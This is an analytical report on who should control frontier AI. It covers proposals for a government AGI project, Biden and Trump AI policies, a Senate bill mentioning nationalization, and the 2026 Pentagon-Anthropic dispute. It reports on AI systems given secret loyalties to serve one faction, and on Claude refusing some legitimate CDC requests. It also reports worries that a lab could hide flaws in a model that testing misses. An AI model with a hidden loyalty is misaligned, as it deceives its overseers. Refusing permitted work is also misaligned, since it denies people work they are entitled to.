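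Forethought fears that a government AGI project would make a coup easier. Its concern about government officials is the same as Aschenbrenner's about chief executives. The people running the project could keep its most advanced system to themselves, because no competitor would be forcing them to sell it. They could also give the system a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve the government while serving one leader or faction, and few outsiders would have the expertise to notice. Elections restrain a president partly because soldiers, police and civil servants will obey the winner. A leader whose AI could do enough of their work would depend on them less.

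The Manhattan Project gives the objection some support. An elected government ran it, but according to Belfield, that government hid a significant part of the funding from the Cabinet, the vice president and Congress, and the public never debated whether to build, test or use the bomb. He argues that a partnership would be harder to run in secret, because allies and companies would want to know what they were paying for, and a leader would struggle to persuade all of them to join a secret plan.

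Forethought also considers letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them, and barring the project from buying advertising, investing in media companies or lobbying. The weakness of these safeguards is that a lab with competitors has to sell its systems to survive, whereas a monopoly would sell them only as long as its policy required, and the people in charge could change the policy. Forethought had not seen a plan nearly strong enough to prevent this.

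Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a more detailed set of restraints, designed mainly to prevent accidents. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with binding powers. The board would have to approve any training run at a new scale, and a supermajority of its members would have to approve each later checkpoint, such as the model's first use inside the project. The president could stop a training run alone but could not start one at a new scale without the board's approval. Any member of the technical staff could halt a run immediately, but more senior people would have to approve extending the halt.

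Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as a model for appointments. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from one party. Experts chosen this way would be unelected, like a company's leaders, but they would have a connection to the public that those leaders lack, because elected politicians would pick them and a statute would define their powers.

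The board would have little say over how the government used a finished model. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to technical safety as far as possible, partly to keep it from becoming too powerful, and leave strategy to other officials. A president who wanted to use the system against domestic opponents might therefore face resistance from the courts, Congress and the project's own staff, but probably not from the board. Hastings-Woodhouse says concentration of power deserves serious consideration but leaves it outside the paper's scope.

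Barnett and Scher doubt that keeping several labs would spread power as much as Forethought hopes. They expect the current path to produce massive economic inequality even with several developers, and they note that people could still seize power through extortion or other means. They call the net effect unclear, but they rate the risk of lock-in higher for a national project, so they disagree with Forethought mostly about how much protection competition provides.

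Aguirre argues that governments should prevent AGI instead of building it. They would cap the computing power that anyone could use to train or run an AI system, make developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable for harm, and require proof of safety before anyone built one. Companies could still sell more limited tools. He thinks humanity as a whole should decide deliberately whether to ever build something more powerful, instead of leaving that to a race between companies and nations.

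This extends the legitimacy claim to a far larger public, which no existing institution could consult. Whoever enforced the caps would also gain great power over the world's chips. Barnett and Scher, who favor a global halt, warn that central control of computing power carries a major risk of authoritarian control.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that the promotion of AGI itself displaces democratic oversight and presents private companies and investors as the rightful stewards of humanity's technological future. This more skeptical objection applies to the whole debate, which took AGI forecasts seriously enough to plan around them. If it is right, a government that launched an AGI project because of those forecasts would already have let the industry set its goals.

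### Whether officials used the proposals

The evidence that these researchers drew on official ideas is clearer than the evidence that officials drew on theirs. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the commission's 2024 recommendation when discussing the prospect of a government project, as do Barnett and Scher. Belfield says people had repeatedly asked him whether the United States should include its allies "when" it does a Manhattan Project for AI, but he doesn't say whether any of them were officials.

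According to The Cairo Review, the question of when a government would take over a frontier lab came up mostly in AI safety circles, speculative scenarios and classified policy discussions before the Pentagon's confrontation with Anthropic in early 2026. If any of these papers influenced the classified discussions, the public record would probably not show it.

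## October 2024–November 2025: federal plans leave frontier development with companies

Joe Biden and Donald Trump published AI plans that did not include a government AGI project, while researchers debated who should command one. Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024. Trump replaced Biden's AI policy in January 2025, released an action plan and an order on "woke AI" in July, and started a federal program for AI in science in November. All five documents leave frontier development with companies, and neither president objects in them that the people running those companies are unelected. A Senate bill of September 2025 mentioned nationalization, but it was still in committee in June 2026.

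### Biden's memorandum

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came out on October 24, less than four weeks before the China commission called for a Manhattan Project-style AI program. Biden began by saying that American security institutions had pioneered radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion, but that the latest shift in AI had "occurred mostly outside of Government", with private companies holding much of the computing power and expertise behind it.

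Aschenbrenner had started from the same fact and found it alarming. Biden made the race argument, concluding that the government should work "in partnership with industry" because it otherwise risked losing ground to strategic competitors. His economic adviser, Lael Brainard (2024), in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*, likewise called keeping the lead in the most advanced models vital for national security.

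The memorandum relied on voluntary cooperation to address dangerous models. Within 180 days the AI Safety Institute, an office in the Commerce Department, was to try to test at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". It would check whether the models could help with such things as cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. The National Security Agency and the Energy Department would develop classified tests for cyber and nuclear risks, and the Energy Department would also build secure ways to bring companies' models into its facilities. If the institute found a serious danger, it would tell the developer and recommend a remedy. The memorandum gave the institute no power to delay a release, so a developer that disagreed could still launch the model.

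Biden comes closest to the legitimacy claim in a passage on how the government itself uses AI. He wanted that use to respect "the President's authority as Commander in Chief" to decide when to order military operations, and to stay within a "responsible human chain of command". These requirements would make sense even without a foreign rival, and they closely match the claim's second premise, that such decisions belong to people who answer to the public. But the passage is about how agencies behave, and is most naturally read as guarding against a machine or a careless official displacing a commander's judgment. Biden did not go on to say that company executives lacked the standing to make decisions about AI.

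He also ordered the executive branch to write a framework for its own use of AI that would prohibit some uses and require safeguards for others, with a procedure for waivers. The public part of the memorandum does not address what should happen if a supplier's usage policy is stricter than those limits, the issue the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over in 2026.

### Trump removes the compulsory part

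Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the notes to the US Code on CounselStack. The revocation removed the legal basis for making developers share their safety-test results, which was the main requirement the federal government had placed on the frontier labs.

Three days later, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) directed officials to find and undo any action taken under the revoked order that hindered Trump's policy. The review covered Biden's memorandum because he had issued it to carry out an instruction in that order.

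Trump's policy was to sustain and enhance "America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, the economy and national security. He credited the country's lead to free markets, research institutions and "entrepreneurial spirit". On this view, private control of AI contributes to American success, so there is little reason to end it. Trump did not argue that companies lack the legitimacy to hold decisive power over AI. He came closest when he complained about AI systems with "engineered social agendas", but this is an objection to what some developers build, which they could change without giving up control.

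### The AI Action Plan

The January order gave officials 180 days to write a plan. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on July 23 under the heading "Winning the Race". It opens with a statement from Trump that breakthroughs in fields such as AI could "reshape the global balance of power", which is close to the first premise of the legitimacy claim. He concludes that the country must "harness the full power of American innovation". The plan's introduction calls for removing regulatory barriers that hinder the private sector.

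The first part of the plan called for officials to ask businesses which federal rules held back AI, and for agencies to revise or repeal rules that did so unnecessarily. Agencies with AI-related funding to award were to consider whether a state's own AI rules might make that funding less effective. The plan also called for a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, to check whether they unduly burdened AI innovation.

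The plan says in passing that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer", which conflicts directly with the legitimacy claim. The remark concerns only the choice between publishing a model's weights and keeping them private, so it would be unfair to treat it as a theory of who should govern superintelligence. Still, publishing weights is irreversible, and someone who thinks that militarily decisive AI belongs under public control would want the government to make this decision in particular. The passage makes no exception for models with dangerous capabilities.

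It comes closer to one in a passage about protecting American technology, which says the government must work with industry to balance the spread of advanced AI against national security. The only action it recommends there is helping the labs defend themselves against hackers, insiders and other threats. Researchers had used the same threats to argue for a government project. The administration accepted that the threats were real but offered the companies help with security instead.

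AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a policy database's copy of the text, keeps much of Biden's approach to testing. It directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, to evaluate frontier systems for cyber and weapons risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". Biden's testers were also meant to consider discrimination and civil rights where appropriate, but the plan drops this. It adds a reason for testing based on international competition, arguing that because American models are ahead, the dangerous capabilities found in them are ones that foreign adversaries will soon have.

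The plan told the Pentagon to adopt AI "aggressively". The Pentagon was to list tasks to automate and, once the automation of a task worked, move that task permanently to AI as quickly as practicable. It would also set up a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, and help write standards for data centers that could withstand the most capable foreign attackers. The military was signing contracts with frontier labs that summer. The uses that the labs' policies excluded would matter more as the military rebuilt more of its daily work around their models, but the plan doesn't address whether the government's terms or the labs' should prevail.

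### Private computers in an emergency

Under the plan's most far-reaching military provision, the Pentagon was to prioritize agreements with cloud companies and other operators to "codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency" (DefenseScoop, 2025). The stated purpose was to prepare for a significant conflict.

A company generally has to accept a DX-rated order, but here it would negotiate beforehand over how much capacity it must release, how fast and at what price. The two sides would also need to agree on a careful definition of "emergency", because dozens of declared national emergencies are in force in the United States at any time, mostly as the legal basis for sanctions.

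Suppose a cloud company runs 100,000 AI chips and rents 60,000 of them to a lab that is training its next model. An agreement entitles the Pentagon to 50,000 chips within a week of a major war breaking out. If the cloud company takes them all from the lab, the lab has 10,000 left and its training run probably stops. But the lab still owns its existing models, its usage policy still applies to them, and the Pentagon gains no right to any model it had not already licensed. Such an agreement could therefore halt frontier research without giving the state control over its results.

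The plan mentions the Defense Production Act only as one of several possible sources of money for new manufacturing technology, although the administration could have proposed using the act to compel the companies.

### The order on "woke AI"

On the day the plan came out, Trump also signed the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order on large language models, the kind of AI that answers questions in ordinary prose. Trump complained that one major model had changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers in pictures. The order nonetheless says that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private marketplace. It set a stricter rule for the government's own purchases, requiring agencies to buy only models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, meaning that developers had not deliberately built partisan judgments into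 the answers.

New contracts would contain these conditions. If a company broke them and did not fix the breach within a reasonable period, the agency could end the contract and charge the company for removing the system. A company could meet the neutrality condition by disclosing information such as its model's standing instructions, and officials were to avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable.

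The government used its purchasing power to influence what companies build. A lab could refuse its conditions and keep selling to other customers. But labs usually train one model for many customers, so a condition set for federal agencies might also affect the model the public uses, unless the lab made a separate version for the government.

The order does not depend on competition with China, so it passes the first part of the legitimacy test. It fails the second because Trump's complaint is about bias, and a company could answer that by making its model neutral. The order also lets officials make exceptions, as appropriate, for national security systems, where the legitimacy claim matters most. It covers which models the government may buy, whereas the Pentagon's later demand for "any lawful use" concerned what it could do with a model after buying it.

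### What the Genesis Mission builds

Trump launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025) put the Energy Department in charge of building the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system for doing research with AI. The Department of Energy (2025) said the mission would double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

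The platform combines resources the department already has with some it would need to build. Suppose researchers want a material that can survive inside a fusion reactor. They would use the department's supercomputers to train a specialized materials model on federal data from decades of experiments. AI agents would then use that model to propose candidates, and robotic laboratories would make and test the most promising ones. The order calls for specialized models like this across a range of sciences and does not mention AGI.

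The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The department had 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one of them. All of this depended on funding from Congress, because an executive order cannot appropriate money.

Companies would contribute cloud computing, advanced AI, data and expertise under agreements such as cooperative research contracts, in which a company and a federal laboratory share the work. The order requires the secretary to write policies on protecting trade secrets and on who owns and may license the resulting inventions, including those from AI-directed experiments, but it does not itself decide who owns them. It also does not let the department force an unwilling company to provide a model.

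Trump called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Energy Department and its national laboratories did grow out of that project. But the wartime government owned and commanded the bomb program, while under the Genesis Mission the government runs its own research platform and frontier labs stay outside it or join on negotiated terms. The commission had used the Manhattan Project's name for a program to acquire AGI, so the two proposals have less in common than the shared comparison suggests.

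For now, the order is better evidence of interest in AI for science than of a plan to compete with OpenAI, because its purposes are all scientific. It does ask for computers capable of "large-scale model training" and doesn't forbid training a general model on them. The platform could therefore grow into a government frontier lab, but Congress would have to pay for that.

The stated reasons for the mission are again a race, this time for "global technology dominance", and the benefits of faster discovery. The statements closest to the legitimacy claim are that partnerships should "maximize public benefit" and that the mission will multiply the return on "taxpayer investment". These concern who gains from public money and leave open whether an unelected executive should decide how a powerful model is used.

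| Measure | Step on the scale of state control | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing under Biden's memorandum | 3 | Labs could decline to take part |
| Revocation of Biden's 2023 order | Removes a step 4 measure | Ended compulsory sharing of test results |
| Model testing under the Action Plan | 3 | Done in partnership with the labs |
| Emergency computing agreements | 1 or 2, depending on the terms | Cloud companies would agree in advance |
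| "Woke AI" order | Closest to 2 | The state sets conditions, but companies may refuse to sell |
| Genesis Mission, dealings with companies | 1 or 2, depending on the terms | Companies join by agreement |
| Genesis Mission, the government's own models | 6, for those models only | No frontier lab changes hands |

### The bill that mentioned nationalization

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted to require much more of AI companies. They introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, two months before the Genesis order. Like the order, the bill gives the Energy Department the central role, in this case housing a program to test the most advanced AI systems.

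According to the bill-tracking site PolicySoup, the act would require developers to take part in the tests and, on request, hand over materials that could include a model's code, weights and training data. The program would have to start within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and noncompliance would cost at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter, another bill tracker. A full year of noncompliance would therefore cost at least $365 million, which would ruin a small developer, though a large lab could pay it for some time.

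Under the bill's text on Congress.wiki, the program must develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", to prevent or manage superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise". The clause does not specify how likely superintelligence must seem, or to whom. The bill neither orders nor recommends nationalizing a lab. Separately, the energy secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight of advanced AI.

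The clause is based on the danger of superintelligence, and the program must also assess whether AI systems could pose existential threats to humanity. That reasoning would apply equally to a lab whose directors had won a public election, so it differs from the claim that companies lack the legitimacy to hold decisive power. The procedure still serves that claim's purpose, because officials would give evidence and a recommendation to elected legislators, who could then debate what the state should do. Under soft nationalization, legislators might never get that chance.

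The compulsory testing belongs at step 4 of the scale. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill gives the Energy Department no formal power to regulate developers, but calls it a "de facto regulatory scheme" because of the required disclosures and penalties, and predicts that active regulation will follow. The demand for weights could matter even more than the fines, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A department that collected weights for testing would also have the technical means to use the models for other purposes, and only legal limits and its own restraint would prevent it. The nationalization option would be step 6 only if the government later adopted it.

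The bill provides no new funding. BillTrack50 reports that the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who chairs a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee, became a cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that her support might be enough to get the bill considered in committee, but that opposition from the AI industry could still stop it. In June 2026, LegisLetter still listed the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced as the latest action. The Lobby News mentions hearings in the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, but the other trackers do not show them.

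## January–February 2026: the Pentagon demands "any lawful use" from Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over what should happen when a company's usage policy forbids something the law allows the military to do. Neither Biden's memorandum nor Trump's plans had settled that question. The dispute began as a negotiation over contract terms, but by February 27, when the talks broke down in public, the president and the defense secretary were both arguing that the decision belonged to the country's elected leadership.

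### How the labs' military terms had changed

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed the phrase but kept a rule against using its services to develop or use weapons. In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped that promise in February 2025.

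Anthropic kept its general restrictions but made exceptions for government customers. In June 2024 it began letting selected agencies use its model, Claude, to analyze foreign intelligence. By January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The court issued the order in August 2026, in a lawsuit Anthropic largely won, but most of the facts in it are undisputed. Anthropic's public policy, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*, is stricter than the Pentagon's terms and bans customers from using Claude to design weapons.

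In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to adapt their models for military use. Anthropic's contract, awarded in July, was to run for two years. The Pentagon also cleared the company to support Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. Both of Anthropic's restrictions were in force at the time, and the Pentagon did not treat them as a security problem.

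### From a strategy memo to a Friday deadline

That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives the department's staff access to commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and allow the department and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the negotiating position official policy. His AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department since September 2025, called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

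In the memo, Hegseth gave speed and competition as his reasons. He called military AI a race and wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its makers intend. He did not argue that companies lack the standing to set limits. He also praised private investment in American AI, and one of his headings ranked competition above centralized planning, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to run the labs himself.

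The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude to help plan the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. According to Breaking Defense, an Anthropic spokesperson would not discuss the raid and said only that every customer, including the government, had to follow the company's usage policies. By February, Hegseth had put the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic under review.

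Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept all lawful uses. (A Pentagon spokesman later made it 5:01.) This was more than four months before the deadline in his memo. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions.

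The Pentagon sent new contract language overnight before the deadline. An Anthropic spokesperson said the new language made "virtually no progress" because the accompanying legal wording would let the military disregard the safeguards "at will" (Nolan, 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*). On February 26, Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's demand.

Trump answered at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that already relied on it six months to do so. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the changeover. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The formal letter is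 dated March 3, and Anthropic received it on March 4.

### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which Amodei described as weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. He supported the use of Claude for foreign intelligence, operational planning and cyber operations. He also called partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracy.

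Amodei's objection to mass surveillance was mainly political. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a picture of any person's life, automatically and on a massive scale, while human analysts could study only a limited number. Amodei concluded that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with AI. In his emails to the Pentagon, he also raised the technical risk that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

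Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly technical. He wrote that current frontier models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets alone, and that using them this way would endanger civilians and American troops. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defense. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

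The legitimacy claim has more force against the first refusal than against the second, on weapons. In the first, the company rejected a legal practice as incompatible with democratic values, which is a policy judgment that voters and legislators have more right to make. The refusal on weapons is more like a manufacturer's warning that its product can't safely do a job, which gives the buyer information. But it also involves some policy, because how many mistakes a weapon may make depends partly on what will happen without it, and commanders routinely accept weapons that sometimes fail.

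### The Pentagon's case

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, argued that the law already covered mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. He told reporters that surveillance laws had "been run through the democratic process" and that the department had regulated autonomous weapons for years. The Pentagon also said publicly that it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or take people out of targeting decisions. On this view, a further promise to a supplier would add little beyond making the supplier a second judge of the military's conduct.

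Neither "mass" surveillance nor a "fully" autonomous weapon has a sharp boundary, so letting the supplier also judge what those terms cover could cause real trouble. A supplier that could withdraw over its own reading of them would have some power over operations, even if it never meant to use it. Michael later stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting on December 4, 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.

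Michael's example was a drone swarm approaching a base faster than people can react. Suppose the base has built its air defense around Claude, and 40 drones are 90 seconds away. The commander can let the system choose targets and fire by itself, which would breach the contract, or spend the 90 seconds on the phone with Anthropic. A company would mostly risk losing a contract if its restriction left a base undefended, whereas an officer who misuses a weapon can face a court-martial.

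The government also cited an actual failure, in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the commercial model, which has stricter safeguards than the version for national security customers, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The episode shows that a safeguard can obstruct legitimate government work, but it did not involve Anthropic's two military exceptions.

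The drone example is weaker than it seems. The Navy's Phalanx gun has been able to detect and shoot at incoming missiles automatically for decades without a language model, and Anthropic's terms did not restrict it. The exception applied only to Claude, so it would have hurt a commander only if the military had made its defenses depend on Claude. Anthropic also had no technical way to enforce its terms, because it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. As for the phone calls, the District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

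The argument that law already governs these uses has a larger gap, because no federal statute bans fully autonomous weapons. The main rules are in a 2012 Pentagon directive, since revised, that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon can rewrite the directive, and Hegseth had just told officials in his memo to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his strategy. Where Congress had not legislated, "any lawful use" therefore left the Pentagon, which wanted to use the model, to decide much of what was allowed.

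### How a contract dispute became a legitimacy claim

In February, before Hegseth met Amodei, Michael framed the dispute as a question of democracy. He told reporters after a conference on microchips that the Pentagon would not let one company set policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". "That is not democratic," he said, adding that making policy was up to Congress, the president and the agencies.

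On February 26 Michael accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control" the military. He also attacked Claude's constitution, the values and principles Anthropic trains its model to follow, as an attempt to impose "corporate laws" on Americans. The same day Pentagon chief spokesman Sean Parnell posted the deadline on X. Parnell refused to let "ANY company dictate the terms" on which the military makes operational decisions, according to KRMG's *Anthropic CEO says AI company cannot in good conscience accede* (2026).

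| Date in 2026 | Official | Wording | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 9 | Hegseth | Models "free from usage policy constraints" | Winning a race |
| February, before the 24th | Michael | "That is not democratic" | Elected branches and their agencies make policy |
| February 24 | Hegseth | Other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" | The military's control of its operations |
| February 26 | Parnell | "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms" | The military's control of its operations |
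| February 27 | Trump | "That decision belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF" | The president and his appointees decide |
| February 27 | Hegseth | "not unelected tech executives" | The president and the public decide |

In his post, Parnell objected to an outsider's influence over the armed forces. This sounds like a claim about legitimacy, but he did not mention accountability to voters, and an unelected government could make the same objection. He also argued on practical grounds that unrestricted use would keep Anthropic from "jeopardizing critical military operations".

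Hegseth's post the next day is much clearer. He wrote that "the Commander-in-Chief and the American people alone" would determine the destiny of the armed forces. His reason would hold even if the United States had no rivals, and he objected to the executives because they are unelected, so the post meets both parts of the test for a legitimacy claim. Trump's post does too, although he mixed the claim with complaints about a "radical left, woke company". Anthropic could have answered those complaints by changing its politics, but it would still have been unelected.

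Jeremy Lewin, an under secretary of state, stated the principle most broadly. In a post quoted in *Anthropic and the DoW*, he denied that the dispute was about Anthropic or its particular conditions and wrote that technology deeply embedded in the military must be under the "exclusive control" of elected or appointed leaders. Read literally, this goes well beyond "any lawful use". But the administration was asking only for a change to the contract, and suppliers that had agreed to one kept control of their own labs.

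The officials also disagreed about which part of the government should decide. Michael named Congress first, while Hegseth and Trump named the commander in chief and left Congress out. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief but gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces. Michael's version is a good reason to ask Congress for a law on surveillance and autonomous weapons, while Hegseth's version leaves both questions to the president, whose appointees were already deciding them.

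### Could the Defense Production Act have changed Claude?

The act's ordinary priority orders would have been of little use, since the Pentagon already had Claude and wanted different terms. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) examined two stronger orders that Hegseth might have had in mind. One would remove the restrictions from the contract, and the other would make Anthropic retrain Claude.

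For the first, the government could argue that it wanted the same product on new terms, since the weights would not change. The act also lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for national defense. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no one an unrestricted Claude. A company may normally refuse an order on such grounds, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

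Rozenshtein thinks the allocation power's breadth arguably favors the government. That power has rarely been used since the Korean War, so courts have said little about its limits. But they have grown skeptical of officials who claim vast powers under ambiguous laws, as when the Supreme Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

An order to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend. A retrained model looks more like a new product, and the act does not clearly let the president make a company produce something it doesn't normally make. The government's best textual argument is that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. The closest precedent is a 2016 case in which a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the government get into a locked iPhone. That case arose under a more general law, so the government's position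 against Anthropic would have been stronger. But Anthropic could also have argued that its training choices are speech, which the First Amendment protects from compulsion, though courts have not settled that question.

Changing the contract might not have been enough for the Pentagon. Anthropic's restrictions were contractual, but the company also trains its models to follow certain values, and Nolan reports that it had built safeguards into Claude itself. Claude could therefore have refused requests that the new contract allowed. The Pentagon would then have needed the retraining order, for which it had the weaker legal case.

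Either order would have been step 4 on the scale of state control. Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would also have amounted to a takeover, because the government would have been directing a frontier lab's development work against the lab's will.

The threat could work without an order, because a company facing criminal penalties might give in before any court ruled. It also drew criticism from Democrats. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, who accused Trump and Hegseth of using the act "to extort American companies". Parnell's post on February 26 mentioned only the loss of the contract and the designation. Lawfare reported that by Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat to use the act.

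### What a supply-chain designation does

The law that Hegseth used instead, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, goes back to 2010, when Congress was worried that a global technology industry left military networks open to attack. The law lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier if an adversary might sabotage a national security system, or secretly add unwanted functions to it, to spy on it or stop it from working. These systems include those used in intelligence, military command and weapons.

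The secretary must first consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also notify Congress. The supplier doesn't get the hearing that normally comes before the government bars a contractor, probably because legislators had foreign adversaries in mind.

Hegseth's post went much further than this law allows. He declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Under that ban, a manufacturer building a targeting system for the Army could not buy Claude for that system, for designing airliner parts, or for payroll.

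| Use of Claude | Under section 3252 | Under Hegseth's post |
|---|---|---|
| Army targeting system | Must stop, if the secretary excludes Anthropic | Must stop |
| Airliner parts | May continue | Must stop |
| Payroll | May continue | Must stop |

A manufacturer that earned most of its money from the Pentagon would probably have stopped using Claude entirely, whatever its lawyers thought of Hegseth's post. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) told customers that Hegseth had no authority for the wider ban. The formal letter covered only national security systems, and Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, took this as confirmation that most customers were unaffected. By then more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, many of them afraid of being associated with the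 company. Section 3252 also does not let a defense secretary bar civilian agencies from using a product, and that part of the ban came from Trump's order.

Unlike an order under the Defense Production Act, a designation excludes a supplier and gives the government no control over its models or research. Anthropic could keep training more powerful versions of Claude with the same exceptions in its terms, and the executives whom Hegseth called unelected would still decide what those versions could do. The legitimacy claim, which had seemed to support public control of the technology, served here as a reason for the government to give up one supplier's version of it.

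### Essential and dangerous at once

Amodei called Hegseth's two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. The threats don't logically contradict each other, since a country can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and would have good reason to worry if it did. Hegseth also presented them as alternatives. Either Anthropic would supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms, or the Pentagon would get rid of it.

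The objection is stronger when applied to sabotage, the particular risk that section 3252 requires. If Hegseth had feared that Anthropic would plant something harmful in its software, ordering the company to supply more of it would have been reckless. At the February 24 meeting, he said nothing about Claude being unsafe or open to compromise. He also kept Claude in service for up to six months after announcing the designation, but this is weaker evidence because removing it overnight from active systems could also have been dangerous.

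The closest thing to an official reply is a four-page memo that Michael wrote on March 2, three days after Hegseth's announcement. He argued that Anthropic had become a threat during talks that began as a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation". He said the company had insisted on limits beyond the law, claimed an "approval role" in operations and become hostile in the press, and that its leadership had questioned Claude's use during active military operations. He also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during combat. Pentagon lawyers later argued in court that the company could in theory update Claude in a way that endangered national security, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026).

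This would reconcile the two threats, because a model can be valuable even if its maker is no longer reliable. But the details of the argument are less well supported. Anthropic gave evidence, which the District Court notes the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. It can only offer a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it in operations. Amodei had also told the department before February 27 that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude that one of its executives had questioned.

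Anthropic could still hide a flaw in a replacement model, and the tests might miss it. But so could any other lab, and the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other "black box" models. That left distrust of Anthropic in particular, which Michael based largely on how the company had negotiated and what it had told the press. Anthropic could also stop supplying new models, which would be serious for a department that wants each one within 30 days of its release. The usual protection against that is having other suppliers, and the Pentagon had contracts with three other frontier labs.

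Michael was still trying to keep Anthropic as a contractor. On the morning of March 4, two days after calling it a "hostile party", he emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote.

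## March 2026: the public argument over elected leaders and company executives

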